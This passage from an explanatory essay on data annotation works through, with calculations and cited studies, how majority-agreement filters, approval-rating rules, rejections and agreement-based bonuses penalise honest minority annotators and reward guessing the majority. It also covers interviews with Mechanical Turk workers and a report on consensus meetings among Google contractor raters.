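An annotator from the larger group matches the majority on a contested item if at least two of the other four annotators answer A:

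1 − 0.3⁴ − 4(0.7)(0.3³) ≈ 0.916.

An annotator from the smaller group needs at least two of the other four to answer B:

1 − 0.7⁴ − 4(0.3)(0.7³) ≈ 0.348.

Their overall scores are therefore

larger group: 0.6(0.916) + 0.4(0.95) ≈ 0.93,

smaller group: 0.6(0.348) + 0.4(0.95) ≈ 0.59.

Toloka's sample settings would keep the larger group and ban the smaller one, although everyone has answered carefully and nobody has changed an answer. Some of the smaller group would pass at first, because a score based on ten responses can be far from 59%. In any set of ten, an annotator from the smaller group has a 64% chance of scoring below the threshold, compared with 0.4% for one from the larger group. Fewer than one in a hundred of the smaller group would pass five separate sets.

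The table shows how the result changes with the share of contested items. The last column gives the chance that an annotator from the smaller group scores below 65% on ten answers.

| Contested items | Larger group's score | Smaller group's score | Smaller group's chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 94.3% | 83.0% | 7% |
| 40% | 93.7% | 70.9% | 33% |
| 60% | 93.0% | 58.9% | 64% |
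| 80% | 92.3% | 46.9% | 87% |
| 100% | 91.6% | 34.8% | 97% |

The smaller group's expected score drops below 65% when about half of the items are contested. The ban harms that group well before then, because workers are tested repeatedly as they continue. The larger group's chance of failing stays under 1% in every row, so a requester from that group who tried the task would probably not notice a problem.

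The example also assumes that the same people dissent every time. If a different 30% dissented on each contested item, everyone would score about 83% and face the same risk of a ban. Majority scoring does the most harm when disagreement depends on people's stable traits, such as their politics, dialect, or how strictly they judge insults.

As members of the smaller group leave, the expected scores of those who remain fall. If bans reduce the group's share of the pool from 30% to 15%, the expected score drops from 59% to 45%. If the whole group leaves, the chance that two annotators agree on a contested item rises from the original 58% to 100%, and the requester's agreement statistics improve.

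With only five answers per item, a requester would also struggle to tell how many items were contested. An item that splits annotators 70/30 gets a unanimous answer about 17% of the time. If each annotator has a 5% chance of making a mistake on an undisputed item, about 23% of undisputed items will show some disagreement. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained language models on different numbers of judgments per item, drawn from a dataset with 100 for each. Beyond roughly 20 to 50 judgments per item, adding more did little to improve the match between the models' uncertainty and human disagreement. Kohli expects the exact numbers to differ in other settings.

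### Tests on real annotators

Some jobs belong near the top row of the table. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) studied questions about road images, such as whether the object in a picture was a pedestrian. Annotators at Quality Match, a commercial provider, differed from the majority on only about 4% to 5% of answers. The researchers counted every answer that differed from the majority as an error, along with every "can't solve". With questions like these, most mismatches are probably errors.

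Liao and colleagues then predicted which annotators would disagree on which images, so that the provider could cancel those assignments before anyone did them. In simulations, cancelling 60% of the assignments left over 96% of the majority answers unchanged. They note that an annotator with a very poor record could lose every assignment. If a requester did the same with contested items, the annotators most likely to dissent would get no chance to answer, and their views would be missing even from a complete record of submitted work.

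Agreement filters do worse on questions of opinion. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three such filters on two datasets in which other checks had already identified the spammers. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their experience of crowdwork. Between 15% and 19% of each group were spammers. The researchers ranked annotators by average kappa and by two more elaborate scores, MACE and CrowdTruth, and removed the lowest-ranked first.

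On the Mechanical Turk survey, none of the filters separated spammers from honest workers more accurately than keeping everyone did. On the harmful-language data, kappa and MACE beat that baseline only when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and did best at 2% to 4%. When more than about 5% of annotators were removed from the survey, the average answers moved away from those of the honest workers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5%. Their evidence comes from only two datasets. The other 20 they considered were unusable, mostly because they had not kept the spammers' responses or were no longer available. A fixed cut-off such as 65% does not limit how many people a requester removes, and in the worked example it would eventually remove nearly a third of the pool.

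### Estimating reliability with the Dawid-Skene model

A requester can also keep everybody and give some answers less weight. The best-known method comes from a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, who wanted to reconcile patient histories taken by several doctors. The model assumes that each item has one true category. Each annotator has a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, showing how often he or she gives each answer when the truth is a given category. As Passonneau and Carpenter write it, the probability that item *i* belongs to category *k* is proportional to

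π*ₖ* × ∏ⱼ θ*ⱼ*(*k*, *yᵢⱼ*),

where π*ₖ* is the share of all items in category *k*, *yᵢⱼ* is annotator *j*'s answer, and θ*ⱼ*(*k*, *yᵢⱼ*) is the probability that annotator *j* gives that answer when the truth is *k*.

Nobody knows the true categories or the confusion matrices at the start, so the calculation alternates between estimating one and estimating the other. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes the two steps. The first finds the most probable label for each item, given the current estimates of the annotators, and the second re-estimates each annotator, given the current labels. The requester repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

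The result can differ from the majority vote. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. Category 2 is four times as common overall, and the first two annotators often choose 1 by mistake. The formula gives 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.0768 for category 2, so the probability of category 2 is 89%. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowdsourced judgments of which sense a word had in a sentence. It gave confident labels for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the crowdsourced data cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. When a question has a correct answer, the model makes better use of disagreement than averaging kappas does, because it takes account of who disagreed and in which direction.

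The same arithmetic treats a consistent minority as biased. Suppose annotators label 100 posts, of which 20 are clearly hateful, 20 clearly harmless and 60 contested. Five annotators see each post, and everyone labels 95% of the clear posts correctly. On the contested posts, 70% of annotators say "harmless" and 30% say "hateful". If the calculation starts from majority votes, within a few rounds it treats the larger group's answer as correct on nearly every contested post, and so labels about 80 posts harmless and 20 hateful.

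An annotator from the smaller group then appears to label only 19 of the 80 harmless posts correctly, though they get 19 of the 20 hateful posts right. *CROWDLAB* (2022) gives a common way to turn a confusion matrix into a single score, which is to average the accuracies over the categories. By that measure the smaller group scores 0.59 and the larger group 0.97. The weights differ even more. A "hateful" label from an annotator in the larger group multiplies the odds that the post is hateful by 76, while one from the smaller group multiplies them by 1.25.

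Occasionally all five annotators assigned to a contested post come from the smaller group and call it hateful. With these estimates, the Dawid-Skene model still assigns a 57% probability to the post being harmless. It labels almost none of the contested posts hateful, whereas a simple majority vote would have labelled about 16% of them hateful.

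## Rejected work, approval ratings and bans: what a mismatch costs and how workers respond

A worker whose answers are rejected loses the fee for the task and gets a lower approval rating, so a dispute with one requester can shut the worker out of tasks from many others. Down-weighting a worker's answers, as the Dawid-Skene model does, has neither effect, and the worker may never know about it.

### The price of one rejection

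A worker with *A* approved submissions and *R* rejected ones has an approval rating of *A*/(*A* + *R*). To keep the rating at or above a required share *r*, the worker needs

*A* ≥ *R* × *r*/(1 − *r*).

A worker therefore needs 19 approvals to offset one rejection under a 95% requirement, and 99 under a 99% requirement. The table also shows how many rejections workers can receive before they fall below the requirement, depending on how many approvals they already have.

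| Required rating | Approvals to offset one rejection | Rejections absorbed with 100 approvals | With 1,000 | With 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 5 | 52 | 263 |
| 98% | 49 | 2 | 20 | 102 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 10 | 50 |

A 99% approval requirement leaves new workers almost no room for rejections. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) cites a worker on Reddit who complained that the requirement mostly shuts out new workers, not bad ones. The table supports the complaint, since two rejections disqualify a worker with 100 approvals, while a worker with 5,000 can have 50 rejections and still qualify.

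Rejections can arrive together. Requesters on Mechanical Turk had 30 days to approve or reject work, so a worker could finish a long run of tasks before learning that any had been rejected. If a worker with 1,000 approvals and no rejections does 20 tasks for a requester who rejects them all, the worker's approval rating drops to 98.0%, and it takes another 980 approvals to get back to 99%. Turkopticon, an organisation that collects workers' reviews of requesters, has petitioned for an end to mass rejections.

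The lost fee is often the smallest part of what a rejection costs a worker. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, cites a median wage of $2.54 an hour on Mechanical Turk, and $4.14 on tasks that require a certain number of approved submissions. He estimates that workers building up a record spend about 140 seconds on each approved task, so 99 approvals take nearly four hours. A worker who spends those hours earning $2.54 instead of $4.14 an hour loses about $6, roughly sixty times the ten cents the rejected task would have paid.

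This rough figure assumes that the worker's rating is exactly at the 99% threshold, that falling below it closes off all the better-paid work, and that such work would otherwise have been available for the full four hours. The two wages also come from a requirement on the number of approved tasks, not on the rating. A worker with many approved tasks and few rejections loses only the ten cents.

Annotators with unusual views use up their margin for rejections sooner. Under the pass mark in Amazon's photo-screening example, a careful annotator who often saw the photos differently from the requester failed about 47% of the time, while one who rarely did failed about 2% of the time. If requesters like this one rejected every such failure and all others approved everything, the first annotator could take no more than about one task in 47 from them without falling below a 99% rating. The second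 could take more than two in five.

A worker's approval rating carries over from job to job, whatever the reasons for past rejections. A requester who demands a 99% rating for a job about opinions is therefore relying on other requesters' answer keys and majority votes to choose whose opinions to collect, and cannot know what was in those keys.

### Months of low-paid work to qualify

Many requesters also set a minimum number of approved tasks. Published papers rarely report the number, so Kummerfeld looked for it in Amazon's blog, worker forums and teaching materials. Amazon's posts gave 5,000 three times and 10,000 once. Forum regulars advised newcomers to put approvals ahead of pay for their first 1,000 tasks, because most of the better-paying requesters wanted a long record. He concluded that requesters commonly asked for 5,000 or more, though some researchers required only 1,000, and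 guides for survey researchers suggested 100.

Workers on Reddit reported taking from a month to a year to reach 5,000 approvals, with a median of 2.25 months. Kummerfeld calls this full-time effort in his abstract, but his calculation assumes 20 hours a week, or almost 200 hours in total. At $2.54 an hour, a worker would earn about $500 in 200 hours, compared with $1,450 at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The median comes from a few Reddit threads and excludes workers who gave up before 5,000, but it gives some idea of how much time a worker near the milestone has spent pleasing requesters.

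Kummerfeld then tested whether the requirement leads to better work. He recruited US workers in 15 groups of about 15 people, sorted by approval rating (97–98%, 98–99% or 99–100%) and by number of approved tasks. In one job, they marked every mention of two entities, such as a person or a company, in a 244-word document. In the other, they rated the sentiment of ten short texts.

Workers with ratings below 99% did badly on both jobs, and fewer than a quarter of them reached the standard he had set on the first. Among workers above 99%, those with more approved tasks did better on the first job, but on the sentiment job those with a middling number of approved tasks did worst. In a follow-up on the first job, he required a 99% rating and only 1,000 approved tasks, and 60 of 92 workers reached the standard.

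The results support a high rating requirement but give less reason to require a high task count. Kummerfeld recommends removing the task count requirement or running a trial to see how low it can go. He is most hopeful about paying a broad group to do a short task and then inviting back the people who did well. He also warns that his findings may encourage requesters to demand higher ratings, which would leave workers more vulnerable to unfair rejections. Huang and colleagues recommend requiring a 98% rating, the median answer when they asked workers what was reasonable. In Kummerfeld's groups, however, workers with ratings between 98% and 99% performed poorly.

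Both of his jobs had reference answers, and he scored workers by how close they came. This is a fair test of whether someone can follow a document and track who is who. For sentiment, a worker passed if their ratings differed from the existing labels by less than 0.15 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A careful reader could have failed by consistently finding the texts gloomier than the earlier annotators did. A 99% requirement may select careful people or people who are good at giving the expected answer, and on questions of taste this experiment can't show which.

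Mechanical Turk has closed, but other platforms, including Prolific, still use approval ratings. In *Should I Reject This Participant?*, an article for the recruitment company CloudResearch, Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig explain that most platforms lower a participant's reputation after a rejection, though the details vary. On Connect, CloudResearch's own platform, researchers can reject a submission and still pay for it, which university ethics boards sometimes require. If losing the fee hurts participants less than losing access to other studies, this option helps them much only when the rejection doesn't reduce that access.

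### Can a rare penalty change behaviour?

According to Edelman and colleagues, almost 90% of researchers on Mechanical Turk rejected less than 1% of submissions, and only 4% ever rejected more than 5%. They attribute this to ethics boards and concern for participants' welfare, and they think researchers have become too reluctant to reject work, because people who submit junk keep their good ratings and move on to the next study. CloudResearch, which sells recruitment and data screening, argues for rejecting more, and the low figures support its case.

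Their advice on when to reject would also protect most honest dissenters. They accept rejection for signs of inattention, such as giving the same answer to contradictory statements, rushing through a page that needs reading, typing gibberish, or failing several simple attention checks, but they do not list disagreement with other participants. They advise against rejecting anyone over a single failed check, partly because careful people sometimes read the question differently from its author, and partly because pass rates on some checks vary with education, income and race.

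The low rejection figures probably describe survey researchers better than companies that bought labels in bulk and used automatic rules such as SimplePlurality. The figures are also based on requesters rather than submissions. If the 4% of requesters who rejected most also posted the most tasks, workers would have had submissions rejected far more often than a typical requester rejected them.

Even a 1% rejection rate is high when the requirement is a 99% approval rating. Suppose each submission has a 0.5% chance of rejection, regardless of the answer. After 1,000 submissions, about one worker in 75 will have more than ten rejections and fall below 99% through bad luck. If the chance of rejection is 0.9%, nearly three in ten will.

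By the same arithmetic, workers near the approval-rating cutoff have reason to be cautious. If a rejection costs such a worker about $6, a 1% chance of rejection is an expected loss of six cents on a task that pays ten. Choosing an answer that halves the risk saves an expected three cents, almost a third of the fee. A worker with thousands of approvals to spare gains much less from being cautious.

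Whether cautious workers change their answers depends on what they think causes rejections. A worker who received Toloka's sample message, "Too low quality", would not know which answer was at fault, or whether the problem was carelessness or an unpopular opinion. Workers who see no pattern in their rejections don't know what to change, and may avoid that requester. But workers who suspect that requesters reject unusual answers may avoid giving them in any job, including other requesters' jobs where nobody compares answers.

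### What workers say about their ratings

Huang and colleagues surveyed adults in the United States on Mechanical Turk who had an approval rating of at least 97% and at least 100 completed tasks. They paid $2.50 for about ten minutes and dropped 59 of the 207 responses as spam or incomplete. Respondents worried about their ratings and resented requesters who rejected work automatically or without giving a reason. A requester's record of approving work affected whether 36.2% of respondents started a task.

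Workers can also leave a task after seeing it. On Mechanical Turk this was called returning the task, and workers who did it earned nothing but kept their approval rating. In Kummerfeld's document-reading job, 216 workers finished the task and 657 returned it. Most of those who returned it probably found it too fiddly for the money. But when a question is contested, annotators who expect trouble over their answers can leave in the same way, and the data then lacks their judgments even though the requester has rejected nobody.

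The survey also shows that workers can satisfy a check without doing what the requester hoped. Some requesters set a minimum time per task so that workers will read carefully, but 41.5% of respondents said they spent the extra time on other things. Respondents had reason to avoid submitting early, since 22.4% said a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast.

Asked about personal questions, 79.6% of respondents also said they would answer untruthfully if a question seemed to invade their privacy, and 17.1% said they would if they feared that someone might use the answer against them. Lying about personal information is different from choosing the label that others will choose, so these percentages don't measure how many workers give conforming reports. They do show that many workers don't feel bound to answer every question sincerely.

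### Following the requester's view

For *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues interviewed nine Mechanical Turk workers in the United States for about 45 minutes each. (Hettiachchi also led the study of gold questions in which workers drew boxes around faces.) The workers shared their screens and talked through their decisions while judging whether tweets were misogynistic hate speech. All nine did this kind of work mainly for the money.

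In most cases the workers put the requester's instructions ahead of their own views. One worker, P-4, said that requesters "are not looking for my opinion". P-8 said that she followed the requester's rules on hate speech even when she disagreed with them, because a worker who ignored the instructions might have the task rejected or get no more work from that requester. P-9 said that being subjective was "a big no-no for me on MTurk", because many requesters refused to pay for whole batches on subjective grounds.

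In what Röttger and colleagues call prescriptive annotation, this is good work. Interviewee P-1 made the same distinction between applying a policy and giving an opinion. He would use the instructions' definition of hate speech if there was one, and otherwise ask himself what he thought hate speech was.

P-4's account fits that division less easily. She said earlier jobs had "conditioned" her to assume that true hate speech involves a call to violence, or at least something worse than political incorrectness. If she brings that assumption to a job that asks for her own judgment, the requester gets some earlier requester's policy, and she may believe it is her own view. She also said that vague instructions made her uncomfortable and that she would normally write to the requester for more guidance. In the past, requesters had given her too little guidance and then rejected her work.

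Two of the nine interviewees described resisting the pressure to conform. P-8 said she sometimes put her own values first and thought it was worth the trouble she got into. P-6, a man in his sixties, assumed requesters were paying for his experience, and he left tasks that clashed with his values. He said his standing on the platform gave him "a bit of power in the system". Both had worked on Mechanical Turk for more than four years. A rejection would do less harm to a worker with a long record, but two other interviewees had worked there just as long and described nothing similar.

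In the remarks that Hettiachchi and colleagues quote, interviewees were trying to work out what the requester wanted, and none describes guessing what other workers would answer. Requesters who use agreement filters seldom announce them, and a worker who doesn't know that answers are being compared has no reason to think about the majority. The two guesses can also differ, for instance when the requester is stricter about insults than most annotators.

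In a separate study, Hettiachchi and colleagues had 109 US workers each label 30 tweets, the first 15 as hateful or not hateful and the next 15 using detailed categories and examples. They measured accuracy as agreement with their own labels. Workers who scored higher on a questionnaire scale for acting on one's principles matched those labels less often, with a rank correlation of −0.61. The researchers suggest that matching the labels required workers to suppress their own values, which people of strong principle were less willing to do.

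A simpler explanation is that workers who scored high on that scale marked more tweets as hateful (a correlation of 0.57). The researchers labeled 90 of the 140 tweets not hateful, so anyone who judged strictly would mismatch more of the labels. A worker who always clicked "not hateful" would have matched about 64% of the labels, the same share as the average worker on the simple choice. Workers who scored higher on another scale, which measures how closely people identify with moral values, matched more labels (a correlation of 0.38).

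On the simple choice, left-leaning workers matched the researchers' labels on 70.3% of tweets, right-leaning workers on 62.6% and centrists on 57.5%. On the detailed version, the figures were 68.7%, 53.6% and 52.5%. If a requester had used these labels as an answer key and rejected, without pay, everyone below 60%, the cut-off in one of Toloka's examples, the average centrist would have failed both parts, the average right-leaning worker would have failed the detailed one, and the average left-leaning worker would have passed both. In the study itself, the researchers excluded nine workers, all for failing attention checks, and they acknowledge that their labels are not the truth about hate speech.

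### How far testimony can go

In their review of annotation research, Munir and colleagues make a much broader claim, that the threat of non-payment forces workers in the Global South to suppress their own cultural views and guess what the requester wants. They call this "performative alignment" and cite three works from 2022: Miceli and Posada on how clients and companies shape data production, Varanasi and colleagues on low-income women who do crowd work, and Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan on the aspirations behind data annotation. They don't report how many workers in those studies described guessing, so it is unclear from the review how common this was.

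Munir and colleagues also write that annotators "frequently report" that requesters disapprove of subjectivity and punish it by withholding pay. They cite Hettiachchi and colleagues, who interviewed nine people, and one other paper. In those interviews, P-9 said roughly this, P-4 and P-8 said something close to it, and P-6 took nearly the opposite view, so "some annotators report" would be a fair summary.

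Interviews are good evidence that a behaviour exists and that the people who do it connect it with pay. P-9 explained clearly why he kept his opinions out of his work, and he had no obvious reason to invent the explanation. But interviews with nine people cannot show how common the behaviour is. None of the nine mentioned guessing the majority's answer. Even if they had been a random sample of workers, that would be compatible with as many as 28% of all workers doing it.

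They were not a random sample, either, because only workers with more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rating above 95% could be interviewed. Huang and colleagues deliberately set a low bar for the field, 97% and 100 tasks, because they wanted to hear from people whom stricter requirements would exclude. Both groups still had good approval records. Neither included anyone who had lost access after honest disagreements, and those people would know most about removal. Both studies also took place in the United States, so they cannot be used to test what Munir and colleagues say about the Global South.

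Self-reports may also be wrong in either direction. Workers might hesitate to tell a researcher, who is also a requester, that they submit answers they don't believe. Others may have absorbed the expected answer so thoroughly that they no longer notice they are conforming, as P-4 half suspected she had. To find out how many people change their answers, researchers have to vary the payment rule and compare what annotators submit, as some controlled experiments have done.

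### Consensus meetings at a Google contractor

Some annotators are paid by the hour rather than by the task, and they can come under pressure from colleagues. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reposts Varsha Bansal's Guardian article of 11 September 2025 about GlobalLogic employees who rate the output of Google's AI products, including its chatbot Gemini. GlobalLogic is a contractor owned by Hitachi. Workers told Bansal that wages started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters", many of whom were teachers or writers or had advanced degrees.

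Bansal spoke to ten current and former employees. One, who asked to remain anonymous, had joined in spring 2024 and worked on five projects. She would see a prompt with two responses, choose the one that better fitted the guidelines, and rate any violations. Other raters then judged the same case. If the ratings differed, the raters met to reach a consensus. In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers".

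A meeting can also improve the data. Much of the work at GlobalLogic involved checking whether responses were true and cited accurate sources, and a rater who has missed an error should change the rating when a colleague points it out. Discussion can also help with harder judgments. Munir and colleagues cite research on hate speech in conflict zones, where annotators disagreed on as many as 71% of cases and local experts had to discuss the context to resolve them. But Casilli, a sociologist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris who studies this kind of work, told Bansal that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway the group and skew the results.

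A rater who is short of time and worried about her job has good reason to give way in an argument over which of two chatbot answers is better, even if she isn't persuaded. Another employee in the article said that her time for each task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. Workers also described rolling layoffs since the start of 2025.

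Google replied that the contractors' ratings are among "many aggregated data points" it uses to measure how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Google neither confirmed nor denied the rater's account of the meetings in this statement, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. If Google uses the ratings only for measurement, a rating changed under pressure would not train a model directly, but it could still make one version of a product look better than another and so influence which version the company releases.

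The account of bullying comes from one person, and the article doesn't establish whether the other nine saw the same thing. GlobalLogic may be able to check if it kept the original ratings, since by her account raters submit them before anyone calls a meeting. It could count how many ratings changed afterwards, compare changes on factual questions with changes on matters of taste, and see whether the same people always gave way.

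## When paying for agreement makes it pay to guess the majority

Rejections and bans punish mismatches, but a requester can also reward matches. If annotators know the reward in advance, one can calculate which answer pays best. Under output agreement, two annotators answer the same item without seeing each other's answer, and each earns a reward if the answers match. An annotator who wants the reward should give whichever answer the other person is more likely to give, which on a question of taste may differ from the annotator's own.

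### The ESP game and the beauty contest

The best-known example is the ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish presented in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004). A server paired strangers at random, showed both the same picture and gave them no way to communicate. They typed words until they had one in common. That word earned them points and became a label for the picture. Each pair had two and a half minutes for 15 pictures. In the game's first four months, 13,630 people produced almost 1.3 million labels.

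The game told players only to "think like each other" and type the same word. It never asked them to describe the picture, but that was the easiest way to match, because the picture was the one thing two strangers had in common. The agreed words were therefore usually good labels, but they tended to be general. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) gives the example of a player who recognises a woodcock but types "bird", in case the partner doesn't know the species.

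Von Ahn and Dabbish had anticipated this problem. Once a pair had agreed on a word for a picture, later pairs couldn't use it, which pushed them toward more specific words. But according to *Rethinking the ESP Game*, players still had a reason to type "obvious" labels, many of which could be guessed from the labels the picture already had. For that paper, researchers wrote a program that played without looking at the picture, and it agreed with its human partner on 69% of pictures. When the program had at least one forbidden word as a clue, it agreed on 81%.

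The economist John Maynard Keynes described the same incentive in 1936, when he compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition. Entrants picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the person whose choice came closest to the average preferences of all the entrants. Someone who wanted to win would set aside their own taste, and also their estimate of most people's taste, because the other entrants were guessing too. Keynes wrote that entrants end up anticipating "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be".

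A player who types "bird" for a woodcock gives a less precise answer, but a true one. An annotator choosing between two chatbot responses cannot give a vaguer answer that is still true. If the annotator prefers B but expects others to choose A, he or she can match them only by reporting the opposite of what he or she thinks.

### The rule for two answers

Suppose an annotator earns a bonus *b* for matching one randomly chosen peer, and believes that the peer will report A with probability *q*. The expected bonus is

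*bq* for reporting A, and *b*(1 − *q*) for reporting B.

Reporting A pays more on average whenever *q* is above one half. The annotator's own preference doesn't appear in either expression. If 70% of the pool will report A and the bonus is ten cents, reporting A earns seven cents on average and reporting B earns three, even if the annotator is sure that B is better.

Output agreement pays annotators for matching a peer. Honest answers earn every annotator the most only if, whatever answer an annotator holds, a peer is more likely to hold that answer than any other. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, call such answers self-dominating and note that researchers usually consider this a strong assumption. When it fails, output agreement encourages annotators to over-report the majority's answer.

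When questions have a correct answer, paying for agreement often rewards honesty. If half the posts in a job are spam and every annotator is right 95% of the time, someone who judges a post to be spam can expect a peer to agree with probability 0.905. But honesty can pay less if one answer is rare. If only 2% of posts are spam, most posts that an annotator judges to be spam are not, and a peer will agree with probability of only about 0.30. Reporting "not spam" then pays better unless the post is unmistakably spam. At this error rate, honestly reporting spam stops being the better-paid choice once spam makes up less than 5% of the posts, even though finding it may be the purpose of the job.

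### When an annotator's own view is evidence

Annotators rarely know exactly how a pool splits, and their own reaction is some evidence of how others will react. Suppose an annotator knows that the pool splits 70/30 on a pair of responses but doesn't know which way. Before reading them, the annotator thinks there is an 80% chance the majority prefers A, perhaps because A is longer and longer responses usually win. The annotator then reads both and prefers B.

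That preference is more likely in a pool that mostly prefers B (0.7) than in one that mostly prefers A (0.3). By Bayes' rule, the probability of an A majority falls from 0.8 to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

and the probability that a peer prefers A is

0.63 × 0.7 + 0.37 × 0.3 ≈ 0.55.

This is still above one half, so if peers answer honestly, reporting A pays better. If the annotator had started at 0.6 instead of 0.8, the same steps would give 0.39 and then 0.46, so reporting B would pay better. The table gives other starting points for an annotator who prefers B.

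| Initial belief that most prefer A | Belief after preferring B | Chance that a peer says A | Gain from reporting A, with a ten-cent bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.42 | −1.6 cents |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.46 | −0.9 cents |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 1.1 cents |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 2.4 cents |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 4.0 cents |

An annotator with no idea what others think (the first row) does best by being honest, since their own reaction is the only evidence they have. The pressure to conform falls on people who know, or strongly suspect, that they are in the minority, and it grows with their confidence. Elmalech and Grosz (2017) likewise warn in *But You Promised* that paying workers for similar answers may lead those who know they hold a minority opinion to switch. An annotator who holds an unusual opinion without realising it will report it honestly and lose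 the bonus more often than expected.

But annotators can wrongly believe they are in the minority. Suppose everyone in the pool starts at 0.8, even though 70% actually prefer B. Each of those people reasons as above and reports A. The other 30% also report A, because they are even surer that most people prefer it. The item gets a unanimous label that most annotators disagree with.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004) describes a similar problem with product reviews. In its example, half of the products are good and half are bad. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A buyer who has a bad experience should estimate a 0.54 chance that another buyer of the same product had a good one, so a reward for agreement favours a false good review. The 55% of bad-product buyers who have a bad experience therefore all have a reason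 to hide it.

The annotator who started at 0.8 does take their own opinion into account. Someone who prefers B thinks a peer will say B with probability 0.45, while someone who prefers A thinks the probability is 0.34. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, point out that holding an opinion can make it seem more common without making it seem the most common. Some corrected payment rules use that difference to make honest answers earn more.

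### Matching a majority of five

Requesters often compare an annotator's answer with the majority of several answers. In the earlier majority-vote example, 70% of the pool preferred A, 30% preferred B, and each item received five answers. On a contested item, annotators who honestly reported B matched the majority about 35% of the time, while those who honestly reported A matched it about 92% of the time. Because a match depends on the reported answer, an annotator who prefers B can get the higher rate by reporting A. With a ten-cent bonus for matching, honesty costs that annotator 5.7 cents per contested item on average, compared with 4 cents when the bonus depends on matching one peer.

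Each annotator who conforms also raises the cost of honesty for the rest. If half of those who prefer B report A, 85% of answers are A. An honest answer of B then matches the majority only 11% of the time, while an answer of A matches it 99% of the time, so the cost of honesty rises to 8.8 cents. To annotators who learn from their results, the pool will look more one-sided than it is, and some who were unsure which way it leaned will become sure.

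### When everyone gives the same answer

The process can end with everyone reporting A on every item without reading any of them. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can earn more by changing only their own answer, because an annotator who reports B when everyone else reports A earns nothing. "Always B" is an equilibrium for the same reason. Waggoner and Chen call such strategies uninformative, because the answers are the same whatever the annotator has seen.

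These equilibria also pay well. If everyone is honest in a pool where 70% prefer A, two random annotators match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If everyone reports A, they always match and save the effort of reading. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, call this "blind agreement". Their example is a worker who checks images for objectionable content and could declare them all clean without looking. Radanovic and colleagues consider it obvious that workers under such a scheme do best if they all give the same answer without doing the task, and they cite an experiment in which participants did so.

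Waggoner and Chen prove that nearly any payment rule has an equilibrium of this kind if the requester can't verify the answers. A better rule can make that equilibrium pay less than honest work, which was Dasgupta and Ghosh's aim.

Strangers who want to agree without doing the work need a way to settle on the same answer. Von Ahn and Dabbish worried that a website might tell ESP game players to type "a" for every picture. They paired players at random, checked that partners had different internet addresses, and could replace partners with recordings of earlier games if players suddenly began agreeing much faster. Coordinating is easier in a labelling job with two buttons, because most annotators could guess that "harmless" is the usual answer without talking to one another. Even without a website to coordinate them, ESP game players seem to have settled on low-effort words, a habit that fits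 Jain and Parkes's model in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*.

### What annotators know in common

Most annotators will neither ignore the item nor report everything they see in it. Waggoner and Chen show that output agreement can reliably draw out only common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. If two players can both recognise a dog but only one can recognise a dachshund, "dog" is the safer answer. Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which players give the answer that common knowledge supports. They also prove that no payment rule can guarantee more detailed answers without assumptions about what the players know.

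Players who reason about one another may not reach even that answer. Waggoner and Chen give an abstract example whose numbers can be applied to a moderation job. Suppose 40% of posts are harmless jokes, 35% are coded insults and 25% are open insults. The first annotator can always tell insults from jokes but doesn't know which insults an outsider would recognise. The second recognises open insults but can't tell coded insults from jokes. Each earns a bonus if their labels match.

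1. If the second annotator is honest, he marks open insults as insults and everything else as harmless, because 53% of the posts he is unsure about are jokes.
2. The first annotator knows that 58% of insults are coded and that her partner will call those harmless. To match him as often as possible, she marks every insult harmless, along with the jokes.
3. The second annotator works out that she will always answer "harmless", so he does too, even for open insults.

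Neither annotator labels any post an insult, though 60% of the posts are insults. On a quarter of the posts, both are certain that the post is an insult. Both are careful and neither holds a minority opinion, but each is unsure what the other will report.

A bias that everyone knows about has a similar effect. Suppose annotators all know that people in the pool tend to prefer longer responses. On a particular item, many may notice that the shorter response is better, but none can count on a peer noticing it, whereas everyone can see which response is longer. If they expect one another to choose by length, the bonus rewards choosing by length, and the data will show a strong preference for long responses even if most annotators no longer have it.

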